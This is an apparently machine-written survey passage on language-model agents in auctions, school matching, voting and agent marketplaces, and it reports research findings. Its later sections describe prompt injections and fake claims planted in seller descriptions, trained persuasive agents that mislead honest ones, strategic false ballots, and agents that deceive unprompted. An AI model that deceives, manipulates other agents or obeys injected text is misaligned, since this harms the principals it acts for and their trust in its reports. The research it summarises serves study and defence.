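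First-price logic was the most common mistake, but it led to bids only $1.84 below value on average. The average error was $5.51 when the plan did not base the bid on the model's own value, as was the case for three-quarters of Gemma's plans. Even errors of this size can cost little. A bidder with a value of $30 that bids $5.30 too low against two truthful rivals gives up about 31 cents of an expected profit of $3.75, because the only auctions it loses by underbidding are those in which the highest rival bid falls between $24.70 and $30.

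The clock's success does not prove that obviousness explains it. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, points out that a clock also makes neighbouring bids easy to compare. A bidder only has to decide whether to stay for one more step, and the choice between leaving at 90 and leaving at 91 matters only if the last rival leaves in between. To separate the two explanations, Zhang uses Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's 2022 experiment with human subjects. Some subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This format is not obviously strategy-proof, yet it removed about half of the difference between sealed bids and a full clock auction. Letting people bid on the clock itself, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, removed only another 12%, too little to distinguish from chance. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40%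 of the difference.

Seeing rivals leave cannot explain the models' improvement, because Zhu and colleagues hid this information. But none of these experiments gave models the intermediate version, so obviousness and easy comparison both remain possible explanations. A partial test is to keep the sealed bid but describe it as an automatic leaving price on an imaginary clock. This description helped less reliably than a real clock. Shah and colleagues found that it helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, it helped Gemma considerably, made Gemini considerably worse, and had no clear effect overall.

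### Why the matching results have no common scale

For matching, Zhu and colleagues used the four schools and the priorities described above, and had students either submit a complete ranking or answer the sequence of questions. With complete rankings, Claude put 5.8% of school pairs in the wrong order, Gemini 7.6%, GPT-4o 1.0% and Gemma 2.6%. With the questions, the recorded ranking error was zero for every model. An earlier draft, *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), described this as near-perfect play, but the later version dropped that interpretation.

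The zero means little because a few answers do not make a ranking. Suppose Student A likes w best but wrongly says no to it, then says yes to y. The record contains only y, so there is no pair of schools to put in the wrong order, and the program records no error.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also checked each answer. Claude got 16 of 194 wrong (8.2%), mostly by rejecting its favourite school, and Gemma got 3 of 210 wrong (1.4%). Gemini made no mistakes in 179 answers, and GPT-4o made none in 188. Claude's 8.2% can't be compared with its earlier 5.8%, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of pairs. A fairer comparison would measure how much value each student lost by not being truthful, which is possible for both versions. Until someone does this, the experiment supports obvious strategy-proofness for auctions but not for matching.

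### Changing the text instead of the procedure

Auction houses and school districts may be unable to change their procedures, but they can change how they describe them. The two most successful additions to the second-price prompt explained the consequences of a bid without directly telling the model to bid its value. The "payoff tree" showed that a bidder who bids above the others wins and pays the second-highest bid, while one who bids below them loses and pays nothing. The safety description stated that "your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay".

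The table gives the average size of the error, counting bids above and below value alike. The baselines differ slightly because Zhu and colleagues compared some texts with separate sets of auctions. The last column shows how often the models' plans used the kind of language that each text was meant to encourage.

| Text added to the prompt | Average error | Plans with the intended language |
|---|---|---|
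| Payoff tree | $3.20 → $1.29 | 33% → 33% |
| Safety description | $3.20 → $1.95 | 0% → 0% |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 → $3.07 | 2% → 43% |
| Consider what others will bid | $3.16 → $3.93 | 28% → 43% |
| Consider what others expect you to bid | $3.16 → $3.87 | 28% → 51% |
| Be risk-averse | $3.20 → $4.71 | 29% → 99% |

Bidders in a second-price auction don't need to think about their opponents, and asking models to predict the other bids increased the average error of all four models. The effect of asking what other bidders expect was less certain. But one prompt about opponents reduced the error from $3.16 to $2.13. It stated that all bidders were rational and knew this about each other, then asked which strategy they would all converge on. Models given this prompt speculated less about opponents.

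The worst-case prompt resembles the comparison behind obvious strategy-proofness, but it had no clear effect. One likely reason is that every sealed bid up to the bidder's value has the same worst result, which is to lose and get nothing. The prompt therefore discourages bidding too high but gives no reason to prefer a bid of 100 to one of 50, and these models mostly bid too low.

The evidence for the two successful texts is good but not conclusive. Both reduced the average error of every model. Zhu and colleagues treated them as two of four primary comparisons, and on that basis both results were statistically significant (p = 0.017 for the payoff tree and 0.015 for the safety description). But they tested 20 texts in all, which made it more likely that some would appear to work by chance. Correcting for this raised both p-values to 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither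 result was significant in a stricter check that treated each model as a single observation, though four models are too few for such a check to detect much.

In deferred acceptance, the payoff tree reduced the ranking error from 4.2% to 1.7%. A safety description explained that a rejection only redirects an application and does not reduce the student's chances at the next school. It reduced the error to 0.2%, or about one wrong pair in every 80 lists. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski had suggested that better explanations might not prevent mistakes in deferred acceptance, because the procedure has no obviously strategy-proof version in general. The safety description prevented nearly all of these models' mistakes, but the experiment used acyclic priorities, so it did not test the description in markets where no such version exists.

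A safety description also has to be true, and participants often cannot check whether it is. Li gives two examples of false assurances, both apparently honest mistakes. The American matching programme for doctors once told applicants that truthful ranking was best for them when it was not, and Google described its early advertising auction as if it were strategy-proof. An agent that believed Google's description would have bid too much. Participants in a clock auction need less reassurance, because they can see the price before deciding whether to stay.

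### Better bids without better explanations

A principal might check an agent by reading its explanations. Zhu and colleagues tested whether explanations improve when bids do, using a program that searched 14,073 plans for 18 kinds of statement. None of the 600 plans written after the safety description repeated the description's point about winning and paying. The share of plans that correctly stated the payment rule was 3.9% without the description and 2.8% with it. The payoff tree more than halved the bidding error but barely changed how often plans mentioned the second-highest price.

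After the worst-case prompt, 43% of plans discussed worst cases, but the bids were no better. The plans that discussed worst cases led to errors as large as those that did not. An auditor who judged the prompts by the explanations would therefore have chosen the worst-case prompt over the payoff tree.

The models may still have understood why their bids improved. The prompt asked for plans of at most 50 words, and a model can use a fact without mentioning it. The keyword search was also crude. When another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted a sample of plans into broad types of strategy, it agreed with the program only moderately. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment that found the reverse pattern in people. In that experiment, by Gonczarowski and colleagues, a new description of deferred acceptance significantly improved understanding but had only modest effects on behaviour.

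Explanations are still useful for predicting and diagnosing individual bids. When a plan specified an amount, the actual bid was almost always close to it, with correlations of 0.97–0.99, so the errors were already in the plans. By contrast, the small models studied by Khaleti and colleagues often worked out the best bid and then chose another. A plan can show that an agent is using first-price logic, so the principal knows what to correct.

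The principal has to look at the bids to find out whether a correction worked. This is easy in a strategy-proof mechanism, because the right bid is the value the principal gave the agent. In a first-price auction, the principal would also need to know how the rivals bid.

### Stronger models and harder mechanisms

Zhu and colleagues' additional tests of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that simplicity matters much less to capable models in familiar auctions. These models already bid almost truthfully under the standard description, so a payoff tree or a safety description could barely improve their bidding. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 45% of their plans as explaining why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of the older models' plans. GPT-5 gave a formal argument for truthful bidding in 55% of its plans, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 43%.

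A formal argument did not guarantee a correct bid, though. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave one, its bids were off by an average of $1.55, because it sometimes analysed a first-price auction instead. This happened mostly after the "price to win" wording described earlier, which had no clear effect on the older models. Economists developed descriptions of this type to make the rules clearer to people, but a designer cannot assume that they also make the rules clearer to every model.

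In a clock auction with 50-cent steps, a bidder with a value of $40 has to make about 80 decisions, while a sealed bid takes one. GPT-5-mini never completed the clock auctions that Shah and colleagues ran. For a strong model in a second-price auction, the sealed bid is probably the better choice. For a cheap model like Gemma 3 27B, a clock or a short explanation may be worth the extra computation.

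Second-price auctions are among the most familiar mechanisms, however, so results from them may not carry over to less familiar ones. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, often misreported under top trading cycles in the experiment by Hoshino and colleagues. An obviously strategy-proof version would be most useful in cases like this, but often none exists. Li proved that top trading cycles has no such version when three or more participants each start with an item to trade. For auctions, *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) describes the single-item case as fully understood and studies how well these mechanisms can do when bidders want combinations of items.

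When a mechanism cannot be made obviously strategy-proof, describing it well may be the best way to help participants. Zhang suggests drawing their attention to neighbouring choices. In deferred acceptance, for example, an applicant could compare a ranking with one that swaps two adjacent schools. Zhang proved that, under mild conditions, an applicant who keeps swapping adjacent schools whenever doing so helps will end up with a truthful list. Prompting language models to make these comparisons might also work, but Zhang's evidence comes from people.

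Even a perfect reasoner can benefit from a simple mechanism if part of the procedure is hidden. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up broadcast rights so that it could sell the frequencies for wireless internet. To decide which stations to pay, it had to check whether the remaining ones could broadcast without interference, a problem with up to 2.7 million constraints. According to Li, most bidders lacked the computing power to verify these calculations. But they did not need to, because each station received successively lower offers and only had to leave when the offer dropped below what its rights were worth to it.

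## Voting by language model agents

An agent gains nothing by misreporting its preferences in a second-price auction or under deferred acceptance, but in most elections with three or more options, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that no ordinary voting rule can prevent this.

Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, such a rule is either dictatorial or manipulable. A dictatorial rule always elects the same voter's favourite among the possible winners. A rule is manipulable if, in at least one election, some voter gets a better result from a false ranking than from a true one.

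Relaxing these conditions allows some strategy-proof rules. With two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the worse option can only help that option win. If chance is allowed, the organiser can draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, though an option with very little support may then win. If voters are choosing a number and each wants a result as close as possible to their own ideal, the organiser can use the median. Suppose five agents want budgets of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The median is 30, and the agent that wants 60 cannot raise it by asking for 100, although doing so would raise the average from 42 to 50.

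Other elections have relied on voters lacking the information, the skill or the will to manipulate them. Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* argues that strategic voting is a more serious problem with software agents because they can compute complex strategies. This argument is about skill. Whether agents also have the information and the will depends on the election and on their instructions.

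### A false ballot that works

The Borda count gives an option points for its place on each ballot. With four options, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. Two voters rank the options B, A, C, D, and an agent's principal truly prefers them in the order A, B, C, D.

| Option | Points if the agent votes A, B, C, D | Points if the agent votes A, C, D, B |
|---|---|---|
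| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

If the agent votes sincerely, B wins. If it instead moves B from second place to last, B loses two points and A wins. Moving B to third would only produce a tie.

The other two voters can also misreport their rankings. If one of them votes B, C, D, A, then B wins again, by 6 points to 5. If both do, B and C tie with 6 points each, although all three voters prefer B to C.

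Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to the next option on each, until one option has a majority. The agent could not have elected A under this rule, because B has two of the three first places. Instant runoff can also be manipulated, but the opportunities are harder to spot. Suppose the agent and another voter rank A, B, C, a third voter ranks B, C, A, and two more rank C, B, A. If everyone votes sincerely, B drops out first and C beats A by three votes to two. If the agent puts B first instead, A drops out and B beats C by three to two, which the agent's principal prefers. To spot this opportunity, the agent has to know which options will drop out and where their votes will go.

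### Why difficulty offers little protection

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began to study whether the difficulty of finding a successful false ballot could protect elections. For some voting rules, finding one is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. Twenty options can be ranked in more than two quintillion ways.

Five options can be ranked in only 120 ways. If an agent knows the other ballots and can run code, it can try each ranking as its own ballot and count the votes each time. A proof that a voting rule is computationally hard to manipulate therefore doesn't protect a small committee choosing among a few options, whichever rule it uses.

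Manipulating an election can be computationally hard in the worst case but easy in most cases, even with many options. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) tested simple methods for constructing ballots that would elect a chosen candidate. With randomly generated votes, the best method found an optimal solution in 99% of about 32,500 elections, and in 98% of those with 128 candidates.

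Large electorates are harder to manipulate because a few ballots rarely change the result. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) simulated Borda elections with nine candidates, using ballots from Dublin West in the 2002 Irish election. Ten manipulators with incomplete knowledge of the other votes became gradually less likely to succeed as the number of sincere voters grew from 100 to 1,000.

In small elections, a lack of information is the more important barrier. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically without seeing the other ballots, in elections with 5 to 21 voters, 3 to 6 candidates and one of eight voting rules. Each network received its voter's valuation of every candidate and one kind of information about the electorate, such as each candidate's number of first-place votes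 or the majority's preference between each pair, and then chose a ranking. They trained the networks on elections for which they had already computed the best ballots.

They measured success as

gain = (value of the result after the network's ballot − value of the result after a sincere ballot) / (value of the best candidate − value of the worst).

If A, B, C and D are worth 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 to the principal in the Borda example, electing A instead of B gains the principal 0.4. The average gain over many elections can be negative, because a false ballot can elect a worse candidate than a truthful ballot would.

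Borda was highly manipulable. Fairly small networks learned to manipulate it profitably when they knew only the majority's preference between each pair of candidates. Instant runoff was much more resistant, even though a voter with full information could manipulate it quite profitably. The least manipulable rules overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, and Split Cycle, which also relies on head-to-head results. Even the best networks could not profit under either rule in one of the three models used to generate elections, in which voters preferred candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map.

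The experiment also showed that computational hardness does not always prevent manipulation in a small election. Manipulating the Nanson rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks learned to profit from manipulating it in two of the three models.

These networks had to learn each rule from examples, while a language model can read the rule and work through a count. The results are therefore a better guide to which rules are vulnerable when information is scarce than to how well language models would exploit those rules.

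### A benchmark that still needs results

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that have all the information they need to vote strategically. The model sees its true ranking, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. An oracle program tries every ballot the model could cast to determine which results are within reach and whether a false ballot would help.

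The benchmark has 600 elections, each with three to five options. The voting rules are plurality (the option with the most first places wins), Borda, instant runoff, approval voting and Copeland, which counts head-to-head victories. A voter can gain from a false ballot in exactly half of the elections. The table shows how a voter that picks ballots at random would score.

| Measure | What it counts | Random voter |
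|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Ballots that improve the result, where this is possible | 22.0% |
| Optimal manipulation | Ballots that achieve the best possible result, where an improvement is possible | 20.8% |
| Near miss | False ballots that fail to improve the result, where this is possible | 70.8% |
| False manipulation | False ballots where no ballot could improve the result | 92.8% |
| Invalid ballot | Responses that do not contain a usable ballot | 0% |

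A sincere voter scores zero on every measure, and the oracle scores 100% on the first two and zero on the others. The researchers calculated these scores as reference points. The paper reports no results for language models, and nobody appears to have published any by early December 2026.

The random scores are still useful for judging future results. A random ballot improves the outcome in 30% of the manipulable instant-runoff elections but only 13% of the Borda ones. A model with a 30% discovery rate would therefore show some skill under Borda and none under instant runoff.

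Two design choices could distort the results. The false-manipulation rate counts any departure from the true ranking, even a swap of the last two options under plurality, where only first place matters. The planned tests also limit each response to 256 tokens. That leaves little room to compare ballots, so a reasoning model could look less capable than it would be with more tokens or a code tool.

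### Voting on behalf of people

A principal may want an agent to vote as they would have voted. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B, both now outdated. In an earlier experiment, 180 students voted on which of 24 possible projects in Zurich to fund with 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers had each model cast 180 votes on the same projects. The models' choices depended on the ballot format and the order in which the projects were listed. Giving the model a description of a student's stated preferences reduced some of these biases, but asking it to reason first did not make it more accurate at predicting the student's vote.

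Newer models can be just as sensitive to the language of the ballot. In *Invisible coalition partner*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote on Swiss referendums in several languages. GPT-5.4's answers were 98% consistent across languages, but Mistral's were only 50%. Mistral approved 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, so two people with the same opinions could end up on opposite sides because they speak different languages.

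*Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. The models' choices were more consistent in simple majority elections than with complex preferential ballots. The trade-off is that a single choice contains less information about a voter than a ranking does. The study also used AI representatives to vote for people who had abstained. This helped restore fair and representative results, particularly under equal shares, a rule that gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Some real abstainers might object to their AI representatives, which the simulation could not test.

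Voting agents have a more immediate use in online organisations known as DAOs. Members of a DAO hold digital tokens that carry votes, but often fewer than 10% of them take part. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on GPT-4o mini cast simulated votes on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, the agent read the text, the forum discussion, market data and the votes cast so far, then chose the option it predicted would maximise the organisation's long-term growth.

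The agent's choice matched the final result in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Most results were easy to predict, since the winning option received 99% of the voting power in the median case. On the 156 proposals where the winner received at most 60% of the voting power, the agent matched only 54.2% of results. The agent still matched 91.7% of all results when it could not see the running vote or the discussion, so it was not simply copying the vote.

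Matching the result is also a poor measure of how well an agent represents a particular member. A member who disagrees with the majority needs an agent that will vote against the majority. The agent in the experiment did not represent any particular member, so the experiment shows that it could predict popular decisions but not that it could carry out anyone's wishes.

About 87% of the proposals had two main options, which leaves less room for strategic voting. However, many of these organisations require a minimum turnout, so it can be worthwhile not to vote. Suppose a proposal needs 100 votes to be valid, and 60 members vote for it and 40 against. It passes, but any one of the 40 opponents could have blocked it by staying away.

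*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of the same name where agents already rank options for real users. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and later joins discussions without the user present. It writes an opinion for the user and ranks competing proposals for a consensus statement. The platform then selects a winner by the Schulze method, which compares proposals in pairs.

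When agents wrote opinions from stored information, the opinions had an average similarity of 0.745 (identical texts would score 1), compared with 0.649 when the agents had interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The agents may have been expressing the model's usual view instead of their users' views, which would also make their votes less independent. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

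Agents on Habermolt can influence the result by proposing statements as well as by ranking them. Low and colleagues expected letting agents propose statements to be a weakness, but two language model judges rated the winning statements as more representative than those from nine other methods. The comparison did not test whether the agents' rankings were sincere.

### Dishonest members and persuaded ones

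Groups of agents often discuss a question before deciding it. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, studied an apparently easy case in which no agent cared about the result. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents had settled on the same number, which had to be one that an honest agent had started with.

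Even without dishonest members, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning Qwen3-14B agents that some members might be dishonest lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although every member was honest in both cases. A fixed rule, such as choosing the lowest starting number, would have solved the problem in one round.

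Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest ones. The groups agreed less often, usually because they ran out of time, and rarely settled on an invalid result. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had told the dishonest agents to prevent agreement. The experiment does not show what would happen if dishonest agents tried to steer the group towards a number of their own.

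A more persuasive member can change the decision itself. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained a model to mislead groups of three honest agents based on Qwen3.5-9B. In a game similar to the one above, it reduced the agreement rate from 46% to 14%. In debates on multiple-choice questions, it reduced the honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 25%.

The debate result is more worrying than it may seem because the final vote counted only the honest agents' answers, so excluding the dishonest member's ballot could not have helped. In a vote without discussion, one false ballot matters only if the others are almost evenly split, but in the debate a single member changed most of the other ballots before the count. An outsider can also do this by placing text where an agent will read it. However, the effect depends on the model. In the agreement game, the attack did not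 work on Gemma 3 12B.

One defence is to have agents judge each other's answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which each agent scores the answers it receives, discards some of those that score below its own and then reconsiders its answer. The researchers tested groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one dishonest one on 100 mathematics problems. The majority answer of the six honest agents was correct 78–79% of the time, compared with 38–49% under an earlier method that relied on each agent's stated confidence. The earlier method did worse because the dishonest agent always claimed to be certain.

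Ju and colleagues found that the same defence was much less effective against their persuasive member, raising accuracy from 25% to only 37%. This is probably because an agent convinced by a bad argument will also give it a high score. Training the honest agents to keep their original answers under such attacks restored accuracy to 69%, but the researchers did not retrain the attacker to overcome this defence.

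### Sincere by training or strategic by instruction

These dishonest members were instructed or trained to do harm. An ordinary agent might vote sincerely even when a false ballot would help its principal. Developers train models to be honest, and an agent that has its principal's ranking can copy it onto the ballot. If most agents voted sincerely, the manipulability of voting rules would matter less than it does with people.

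The evidence for relying on this is weak. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated world where they gathered resources and talked freely. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy, yet 28.65% of messages were deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, compared with 21.65% when they were competing. This shows that an agent can be deceptive without being told to win, and the higher rate among aligned agents suggests that the prospect of beating a rival was not the main cause. However, the study measured deception in messages, not in ballots.

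Incentives seem to matter too, since agents in the matching experiment by Hoshino and colleagues were least truthful under the Boston rule.

Honesty training may also not apply to ballots. A firm that bids less than its value in a first-price auction is not lying, because everyone understands a bid as an offer. A model could likewise regard a ranking as a move under the rules, not a statement of what its principal prefers. It could then follow an instruction to get the best possible winner without seeing a conflict with honesty.

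The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues could test this directly. It uses four prompts: an instruction to vote according to true preferences, an instruction to obtain the best winner possible, a reminder that honest voting is important, and a role as an expert on voting who must find the best ballot. If models vote sincerely only under the first and third prompts, their sincerity depends on the instructions. If they try to manipulate under the second and fourth but fail, they lack the skill. The researchers expect more successful manipulation under the second prompt. This seems likely, since prompts to plan strategically led to more false rankings even under deferred acceptance.

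Until there are results, an organiser should assume that a capable agent will look for a profitable false ballot if its principal tells it to win. Keeping the votes secret until the election closes and using Minimax instead of Borda would each make such a ballot harder to find. An instruction to vote honestly is a weaker safeguard, because each principal writes its own agent's prompt and can gain by leaving the instruction out. In the Borda example, the principal gets A if its agent votes strategically and B if it votes sincerely. If all three principals tell their agents to win, they may end up with C.

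## Text written by others: prompt injection and framing

A participant can change its own report by submitting a false bid, ranking or ballot. It can also try to change another participant's report, as Birch did when its message led Alder's agent to bid 70, or as a persuasive member of a group can before a vote.

Strategy-proofness does not rule this out. Let s be the reports that the rivals would normally send, and s(m) the reports they send after their agents read a message m. Strategy-proofness implies that, for every alternative report r,

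u(f(v, s(m)), v) ≥ u(f(r, s(m)), v).

The attacker's best report is therefore still its true value v. But it gains from sending the message m whenever u(f(v, s(m)), v) is greater than u(f(v, s), v), and the definition puts no limit on that difference. A bidder can attack its rivals and bid truthfully in the same auction. The only false bid comes from the manipulated agent, whose principal neither wrote nor approved the text that changed the bid.

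Deferred acceptance has the same gap. In the earlier school example, Ben got his first choice because Ana's agent misranked the schools. If Ben had written the text that caused the mistake, he would have gained while submitting an honest list. The incentive to mislead another participant's agent disappears only if participants' outcomes don't depend on each other's reports. This is true of buyers at a shop with a fixed price and plenty of stock, but the seller still has a reason to mislead their agents.

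### Random errors and chosen targets

Suppose three agents bid in a second-price auction, and their values for the item are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If they all bid truthfully, the winner's value averages 0.75 and the price averages 0.5. Now suppose text from outsiders makes each agent bid zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If all three bid zero, the seller keeps the item. Welfare below is the item's value to the agent who gets it.

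| Agents still bidding truthfully | Probability | Average welfare | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 24.3% | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.722 | 0.446 |

Welfare falls by 3.7% and revenue by 11%. Revenue falls more because the price drops if either of the two highest bidders is missing, while the winner changes only if the highest bidder is.

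Random attacks manipulate an average of 0.3 agents per auction, and many of those agents would have lost anyway. An attacker who manipulated the same number of agents, but always chose the bidder with the highest value in 30% of auctions, would reduce welfare by 10% to 0.675 and revenue by 15% to 0.425.

If the attacker is one of the bidders, its best target is the stronger of its two rivals. In every row below, the attacker bids its true value.

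| Attack | Attacker's average payoff | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| A randomly chosen rival bids zero | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| The stronger rival bids zero | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.250 |

Choosing the right target triples the attacker's payoff, so an attacker has a reason to study its rivals, even in a second-price auction. A seller would want to raise bids instead. If text from the seller made Birch's agent bid 95 instead of 80 for the printing press, Alder would pay 95.

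### Instructions hidden in a description

In a prompt injection, someone places text in an agent's input and the agent follows it as an instruction. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), this is possible because a model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence marks which parts are the developer's instructions and which are data. A shopping agent cannot avoid the problem by ignoring what sellers write, because it has to read their descriptions to do its job.

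*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how much sellers could gain from this in a simulated market. Customers' agents searched for Mexican restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The researchers compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones. Three made false claims: fake awards and certificates, invented reviews and popularity, and warnings about the dangers of competitors. The other two were prompt injections. The basic one told customers' agents to choose the business, and the strong one imitated an emergency notice telling them to avoid the business's competitors.

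The table summarises how many payments the manipulative business received, on average, out of a possible three.

| Customers' model | False claims | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Usually under 1 | Usually under 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually under 1 | 1.6 for restaurants with the strong version |
| GPT-4o | Some increase | Often all payments |
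| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Clear increase, especially from fake awards and invented popularity | Often all payments |

Qwen3-14B also gave the manipulative business very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. Bansal and colleagues tested no defences.

Every model, including those that resisted false text, favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal, without writing anything false. Showing agents more businesses did not help customers. When Claude Sonnet 4 received 100 search results instead of three, its customers' total gain fell by 65%.

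False claims still work on many models. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine models in 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs overall, but Claude Opus never did. A principal's choice of model can therefore matter a great deal, and an average across models is a poor guide to any one of them.

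### Position, badges and wording

A framing attack changes how an agent sees information without giving it an instruction. Online shops do something similar when they choose which product to put at the top of a page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured such effects on three models in a mock shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges, so better products being near the top could not explain any effect of position.

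They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's chance of being chosen. Their model uses the logarithm of the price, which makes it easy to convert a better position into an equivalent price increase. Let β be the appeal a product gains from being in the top row, and γ the sensitivity to price. A seller who moves into the top row can then multiply its price by exp(β/γ) without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, β is 1.224 and γ is 1.623, which gives a factor of about 2.13.

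| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price increase offset by moving to the top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Chance of selection with a "sponsored" tag, if 10% without it | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance of selection with the platform's endorsement, if 10% without it | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average gain in market share from a rewritten description | 2.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |

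The best column also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom one.

For the last row of the table, Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer's agent. They told it not to invent features. In three-quarters of the combinations of product category and buyer model, the new text had no statistically significant effect. In the others, it raised the product's market share by 9 to 24 percentage points. That is a large gain from a single rewrite, although competitors who rewrote their own descriptions might cancel some of it out.

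Telling the agent to ignore position did little to reduce the position effect. Replacing the web page with a plain text list did not remove it either, so the page layout was not the cause. Telling the agent to prioritise price as well made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, but some of the position effect remained. Allouah and colleagues conclude that shops probably have to change their design, because prompts alone do not solve the problem. One option is to shuffle the list separately for each agent, which would leave the bias in place but stop any seller from benefiting systematically.

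*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the value of marketing cues more directly, in 113,472 trials with seven models. It raises the price of the product with the cue until agents choose it only half the time. If two identical lamps start at $20 each, and agents are evenly split once the lamp with the cue costs $23, the cue is worth $3 to the seller. Comparing the lamps at equal prices would be less informative, because agents might choose the lamp with the cue every time whether the cue was worth 50 cents or $10.

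Sellers can also mislead agents without saying anything false, for example by adding fees late in a purchase or comparing a price with an inflated earlier one. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests whether agents still find the best product for the user in a full catalogue. Using a full catalogue reveals mistakes that a test of individual tricks would miss, such as stopping the search too early.

### Comments that change a rival's prices

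Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, had one firm influence a competitor's pricing agent, whereas in shopping experiments sellers influence buyers. Two or three firms sold similar products that cost $1.00 to make, and each firm's agent set a price in each of 300 rounds. The attacking firm could only reformat or reorder the prices the competitor's agent saw, or add a sentence of market commentary. It could not give that agent instructions.

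Lee and Park measured the results with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The average covers all the firms over the last 50 rounds. The index is 0 if they earn what they would in the competitive equilibrium, and 1 if they earn what they would by maximising their joint profit. With two firms, these profits are about 0.223 and 0.337 per firm, so an index of −1.95 corresponds to zero profit. A lower index means the firms are losing money.

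The most damaging comment suggested that demand was weakening. The table shows its effect with two firms.

| Model | Index without comment | Index with comment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | −3.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −2.76 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −2.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | −2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | −2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | −1.83 | −1.88 |
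| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.53 | −1.92 | −1.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | −1.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −1.45 | −1.90 | −0.45 |
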